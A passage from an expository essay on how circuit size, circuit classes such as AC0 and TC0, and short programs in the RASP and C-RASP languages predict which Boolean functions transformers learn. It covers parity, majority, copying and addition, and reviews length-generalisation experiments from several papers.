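In another experiment, the input contained five easy features that each matched the label 60% of the time and a harder parity feature that always matched it. With 8,000 examples, both the fully connected networks and the transformers fitted about 99.9% of the training data. Both struggled to use the parity feature once it had ten or more bits, except when the easy features were only two bits long. At ten bits, the parity feature needs only four XOR gates. When every batch contained new examples, the fully connected networks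 improved but the transformers often did worse.

The comparison between architectures is not tightly controlled, because the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters as fully connected networks of the same nominal width, and they used a different learning rate and more regularisation.

### Changing what counts as a gate

A defender of circuit size can reply that a transformer's circuits should be measured in threshold gates rather than XOR gates, because a threshold gate (a perceptron) is closer to what attention and neurons compute. Majority then needs one gate. Parity needs at least two, and five are enough for 21 bits. The five gates compute the number of ones in binary by checking for 16, then 8, 4, 2 and 1, subtracting each amount that fits. With 13 ones, they subtract 8 and 4, leaving 1, so the number is odd.

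This change makes majority simpler than parity, which matches the learning results. But five gates is still a small circuit, so its size does not explain why parity is so hard to learn. Hahn and Rofin prove that parity has simple representations at every length, both in circuits of majority gates and in RASP, a programming language designed to mimic the operations of a transformer. Counting the architecture's own operations is therefore not enough to predict how hard a function is to learn.

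The defender could instead count only circuits that attention can implement easily. Parameter norm alone is a poor measure of that difficulty, because layer normalisation can magnify the signal while the weights stay small. A better measure would increase with the precision each weight needs. Parity on long strings would then count as difficult, since tiny errors in the weights make the answer wrong. But a measure of how precisely the data determine the weights is close to the local learning coefficient, and is no longer a count of gates.

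How complex a rule is for a network does seem to depend on the operations the network provides. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replaced the fixed nonlinear functions in a transformer's attention and MLP layers with curves tuned to one task, then froze the curves and trained new networks from scratch. On ordinary addition, the new networks learned two to three times faster than standard transformers. Most of the gains did not carry over to other algorithmic tasks, and many of the tuned designs did worse on those tasks than the standard one.

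The hypothesis remains testable if its defenders fix the costs before training. If they choose them afterwards to match whatever the network learned, "small" just means "learned", which is the empty notion of simplicity that Carlsmith warns about. Three rules on 21-bit strings would separate the main proposals:

| Rule | Two-input gates | Threshold gates | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR of the first two bits | 1 | 2 | 2 |
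| Majority of all 21 bits | More than 20 | 1 | 3.7 |
| Parity of all 21 bits | 20 | 2 to 5 | 21 |

Parity and majority agree on about 59% of all strings. If researchers trained transformers only on those strings and tested them on the rest, the number of two-input gates would predict that the transformers learn parity, while sensitivity and the number of threshold gates would both predict majority. A second experiment could train them only on strings where majority agrees with the XOR of the first two bits. The number of threshold gates would then predict majority, and the other two measures would predict XOR.

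## Program length, circuit classes and generalisation to longer inputs

The gate counts in the last section applied to strings of one fixed length, such as 21 bits. Tasks like sorting and addition take inputs of any length, so a network that has learned the rule should also answer correctly on inputs longer than any it was trained on, which is called length generalisation.

Generalisation to longer inputs is a strict test, because training on short inputs never determines the answers on long ones. Suppose a network has to accept strings with an even number of ones, and trains on strings of up to 50 bits. "Accept if the number of ones is even" fits the data, and so does "accept if the number of ones is 0, 2, 4 or any other even number up to 50". The two rules first disagree on strings with 52 ones, so even training on all two quadrillion strings of up to 50 bits would not distinguish them.

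Circuit complexity does not fully account for generalisation to longer inputs, because a Boolean circuit takes a fixed number of bits. A task with inputs of any length therefore needs a separate circuit for each length, and the circuit for 51 bits need not resemble the one for 50. A transformer, by contrast, applies the same attention and MLP weights at every length.

### Two classes of shallow circuits

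Complexity theorists classify tasks by how their circuits grow with the input. A task is in the class AC0 if circuits of some fixed depth can do it at every input length n, with a number of gates that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n³. These circuits use NOT gates, plus AND and OR gates that accept any number of inputs. TC0 also allows gates that count, such as majority gates.

Addition is in AC0, although carrying looks like a step-by-step process. A carry reaches a digit of a binary sum exactly when both numbers have a 1 at some lower position and every position in between has a 1 in at least one of them. A circuit can check all lower positions at once and combine the results with one OR gate. Majority and parity are outside AC0, because at any fixed depth their AND and OR circuits grow faster than any polynomial in n. At depth two, for example, the DNF of parity has 2^(n−1)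 terms. Both tasks are in TC0.

Under mild limits on numerical precision, everything an ordinary transformer computes in a single pass is in TC0, but nobody knows whether transformers can compute everything in TC0. Some simplified transformers, whose attention heads pick out positions instead of averaging over them, can only compute functions in the smaller class AC0. These results rule out some tasks, but they do not show which of the remaining tasks a transformer will learn to solve in training.

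### Membership in AC0 is a poor guide

In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of 101 to 150. The table shows their eight algorithmic tasks, for networks that learn an encoding of each position.

| Task | In AC0? | Generalised to longer inputs? |
|---|---|---|
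| Majority of bits | No | Yes |
| Three interleaved majorities | No | Yes |
| Most frequent of 26 letters | No | Yes |
| Sorting distinct numbers | Yes | Yes |
| Copying a string without repeated symbols | Yes | Yes |
| Copying a string of two symbols that repeat | Yes | No |
| Binary addition | Yes | No |
| Parity | No | No |

Predicting that the transformers would succeed on the tasks in AC0 and fail on the rest gives the right result for three of the eight tasks. Gate count is no better a predictor. Copying a string of known length takes no gates, yet the transformers failed at it when symbols repeated. They also failed at parity but succeeded at majority, which takes more two-input gates.

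Huang and colleagues also tested transformers on 17 regular languages, which are sets of strings that a finite automaton can recognise. Membership in AC0 was a better predictor here. The transformers generalised on 13 of the 15 languages in AC0 and failed on both of the languages outside it, so AC0 membership predicted 15 of the 17 results. Predicting success every time would have been right on 13. The researchers also considered a narrower class, in which the number of wires grows in proportion to the length of the input. That class includes the language of strings whose last symbol other than 2 is a 0, on which the transformers failed, and excludes the language of brackets nested up to 12 deep, on which they succeeded.

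### Passing information between two halves of a string

Huang and colleagues attribute the difficulty of copying and addition to the amount of information that must pass between distant positions. They consider transformers in which a single algorithm handles inputs of every length, each weight has a fixed number of bits, and attention heads can use position only to look a limited distance back or to follow a repeating pattern, such as every second symbol.

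The researchers prove that when a string of 2N symbols is split in half, such a transformer's computation on the second half needs at most C log N bits of information about the first, where C depends on the transformer but not on N. With limited precision, an attention head can only distinguish a fixed number of groups among the earlier positions. For each group, the computation at later positions uses the number of members and the sum of their values, and both take on the order of log N bits to write down.

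Majority fits within this limit, since a count of the ones among 1,000 bits takes only 10 bits. Copying 1,000 random bits takes all 1,000 bits, so no single algorithm of this kind can copy strings of every length. To copy longer and longer strings, a transformer must keep gaining more layers, more heads, higher precision or larger weights. Addition has the same problem, because adding zero to a number copies it.

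Copying is easier when no symbol repeats, because the network can find the earlier occurrence of the symbol it has just written and output the symbol that followed it. Interpretability researchers call the learned circuit that does this an induction head. When symbols repeat, there are many earlier occurrences to choose from.

However, the argument does not explain the failure on parity, because the second half depends on only one bit of information about the first: whether it contains an odd number of ones. Ruling out parity requires examining more closely which operations a transformer can perform.

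### Short programs in a transformer's own language

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, measured simplicity with a programming language based on RASP, which Weiss and colleagues introduced in 2021. RASP programs can be converted into transformer weights. A line of RASP can apply a function to each symbol separately, or let each position select earlier positions and average their values, as an attention head does. RASP has no loops because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

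RASP can express operations that are hard for a transformer to learn, even though it could represent them. Zhou and colleagues therefore defined a restricted version, RASP-L, whose variables are small whole numbers. Its programs can compare two positions or move to the next or previous one, but cannot do other arithmetic on positions, such as halving them to find the middle of a string.

They conjecture that a transformer trained to near-perfect accuracy is likely to generalise to longer inputs under three conditions:

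- One transformer can do the task at every length.
- A simple RASP-L program describes how.
- The training data are varied enough to rule out any shorter program that fits them but fails on longer inputs.

They suggest as a possible explanation that transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits the training set. This is a description-length principle in which the code is made of transformer operations.

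The table shows an example program in C-RASP, a related language that Huang and colleagues used. The program accepts strings that contain an a immediately followed by a b. The last four columns show its values on the string "baba".

| Line | Value at each position | b | a | b | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Number of a's at the position just before | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Is line 1 at least 1? | No | No | Yes | No |
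| 3 | Is this symbol a b, and is line 2 true? | No | No | Yes | No |
| 4 | Number of positions so far where line 3 is true | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | Is line 4 at least 1? | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The program's answer is the value of line 5 at the last position, so it accepts "baba". Lines 1 and 4 gather information from other positions, which a transformer does with attention, and the other three lines work at each position separately. No line refers to the length of the string, so the same five lines work for strings of any length.

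### Counting, parity and changes of format

In Zhou's counting task, the network receives two numbers, such as 2 and 5, and has to write 2, 3, 4, 5 and stop. A short program can do this. It reads the two numbers from the prompt, stops if the last number written equals the second one, and otherwise writes the next number. Transformers trained on sequences of up to 50 numbers were almost perfect on sequences of 100, and those trained on 60 or more were almost perfect up to 150. When all the training sequences had the same length, the networks didn't generalise. This agrees with the third condition, since a rule that always stops after the same number of steps would also fit that data.

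Zhou and colleagues could not find a simple RASP-L program for parity. The natural method without loops is to add up all the bits and check whether the sum is odd, but on longer strings the sum exceeds any value seen in training. Their transformers did no better than chance on strings five or more symbols longer than those in training.

If the conjecture is right, changing a task so that it has a shorter program should improve generalisation. One such change is to have the network write intermediate steps on a "scratchpad" before its answer. For parity, the researchers put a label before each bit, as in "a0 b0 c1 d1 e0". The network then wrote "+ c − d +", where each letter marks the next 1 and each sign shows whether the number of ones so far is even (+) or odd (−). Each sign depends only on the previous one, so the program no longer needs a loop. Some networks trained on up to 30 bits,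 and all networks trained on up to 40, were perfect on 50 bits.

Scratchpads did not always help. Finding the most frequent symbol already has a short program, and the researchers designed a scratchpad for this task that looks natural to people but takes a longer program to produce. Using this scratchpad slowed training and made even the final answers less accurate.

Addition became easier when the network wrote the answer backwards. In the usual order, the first digit can depend on carries from all the others, whereas in reverse order the network can work out each carry from the digits it has just dealt with. Zhou and colleagues added position labels to both versions and tested the networks on 50-digit sums in which a carry runs through the whole number. Most networks trained in reverse order on more than 40 digits answered every sum correctly, but those trained in the usual order failed.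 Addition in the usual order also has a RASP-L program, but a much longer one. Networks learned to generalise in this order when the training data included many more long carries.

### An ideal learner that picks the simplest transformer

Zhou and colleagues did not define RASP-L fully enough to prove that a task has no RASP-L program. Failing to find one is weaker evidence, because someone else might succeed. C-RASP, which Yang and Chiang introduced in 2024, has an exact definition. Huang and colleagues extended it with the two uses of position described earlier and proved that no C-RASP program computes parity. On a string of ones, the answer of any program without position operations eventually stops changing as the string grows, so it cannot keep alternating between odd and even. Adding position operations does not help, because zeros can be placed between the ones so that position is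 uninformative.

They then asked what an ideal learner would do. For each length n, the learner starts with the transformers that can read n symbols and are right on every input of up to n/2 symbols. From these it chooses one whose complexity penalty is within 1/n of the lowest possible. The penalty adds up the number of layers and heads, the precision, the size of the weights and the rank of some weight matrices. It also includes a term for attention that depends only on position, which discourages accidental links between positions too far apart to occur together in training.

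The main theorem states that if a single algorithm of the kind described earlier performs the task at every length, then for all sufficiently large n the learner's choice is correct on all inputs of up to n symbols. Because such an algorithm exists, the lowest penalty stays bounded, and only finitely many algorithms have a penalty below any given bound. Each incorrect algorithm fails at some finite length, and the learner rejects it once n/2 reaches that length, so eventually only correct ones remain. Every C-RASP program corresponds to an algorithm of this kind, so the guarantee covers every task that a C-RASP program can perform.

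Like the theorems of Jacot and Musat, this one is about the simplest network, which gradient descent might not find. It also assumes that the learner sees every short input, and it does not specify how large n has to be.

The prediction nevertheless matched the experiments on all eight algorithmic tasks and all 17 regular languages. The transformers generalised wherever Huang and colleagues had found a C-RASP program and failed wherever they had proved that none exists. When a program needed no position operations, networks without position encodings also generalised.

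These results show what well-chosen transformers can do more than how a typical one behaves. The researchers chose the network size and learning rate partly by accuracy on inputs of 51 to 100 symbols. They averaged over five runs, and for most tasks they counted only runs that were perfect at the training lengths. This selection favoured generalisation, so the failures are stronger evidence than the successes.

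### Later confirmations and a counterexample

*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) reports the same division in transformers trained on strings of up to 200 symbols and tested on strings of up to 500. Across random seeds, they stayed accurate on regular languages that have a C-RASP program and got steadily worse on the others.

*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) reports that experiments have found only partial generalisation, for example from 50 symbols to 150 or from 40 to 500, and that accuracy always declines on long enough inputs. It also proves that no algorithm can learn length-generalising transformers in the general case. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) gives a positive result for the simplest C-RASP programs, those without nested counts. A learner that picks the least complex program can identify the right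 one from strings whose length grows only with the square of the precision of the program's numbers.

The second rule at the start of this section, which accepts a string if the number of ones is an even number from 0 to 50, appears to be a counterexample. It has a C-RASP program, which counts the ones and compares the result with each of the 26 allowed numbers, so the theory predicts that transformers will generalise. In experiments they do not. Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, argue that the program is too long.

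They prove that two different short programs, from either of two restricted versions of C-RASP, always disagree on some string with a short compressed description, such as "1 repeated 1,000 times, then 0". A training set that contains all such strings is enough to identify the right program, and its size grows exponentially with the length of the program. The program for the even-number rule is long because it makes 26 comparisons. The program for "more than 50 ones" makes only one, with a number that has six binary digits. If k is the limit on the number of ones, the training set that guarantees success grows exponentially with k for the even-number rule, but only as a power of k for the threshold rule.

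Zetzsche and colleagues' experiments fit this difference: networks generalised almost perfectly on the threshold rule and failed on the even-number rule at moderate values of k. However, the theorem gives only a sufficient number of examples. It does not prove that the even-number rule needs that many, so the explanation is plausible but not established.

### Was the language chosen to match the results?

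Using RASP-L to predict what transformers learn risks circularity. If researchers remove operations from a language because transformers fail to learn them, the language will naturally match those failures. Zhou and colleagues describe RASP-L as a learnable subset of RASP, and admit that some of its restrictions "may seem somewhat contrived". Parity illustrates the problem, because the natural ways to compute it in a single pass need operations that RASP-L forbids.

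The charge is partly fair when applied to the original list of easy and hard tasks, since many of the results on parity, addition and copying were already known. It is weaker against the changes of format. Zhou and colleagues used program length to design versions of parity and addition that networks should learn more easily, and a scratchpad that should make a task harder, and the results matched their predictions. C-RASP is even less open to the charge, because it has a fixed definition, derived from what transformers with limited precision can express. Anyone can prove whether a new language has a C-RASP program and then train networks on it. Zetzsche's appeal to program size came after the failure it explains, but Zhou's conjecture already required programs to be simple.

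One of Zhou's experiments compares program length with gate count. A transformer had to compute the AND of 20 bits, but the last five bits were always 1 in training. The full rule needs 19 two-input AND gates. A rule that ignores the last five bits needs 14 and has a lower polynomial degree, the measure Abbe and colleagues used. But in RASP-L, the full rule is a single line that searches for a 0, and skipping five positions would take extra code. The trained transformer gave the right answer on every test string, including those whose only 0 was among the last five bits. Zhou and colleagues say that fully connected networks do not behave this way.

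We would expect that contrast between architectures if the relevant size depends on which operations a network performs easily. Updating a state after each symbol is easy for an LSTM, and in earlier experiments LSTMs generalised well across the same regular languages on which transformers had mixed results. In *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026) built a looped transformer whose position encoding tracks how deeply each bracket is nested. After training on Boolean formulas of depth one and two, it evaluated deeper ones perfectly.

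Size counted in a transformer's own operations predicts length generalisation better than size counted in generic gates. But most of the evidence concerns whether a program exists. Only a few cases, such as the two orders of addition, the AND of 20 bits and the even-number rule, test whether a shorter program has an advantage over a longer one.
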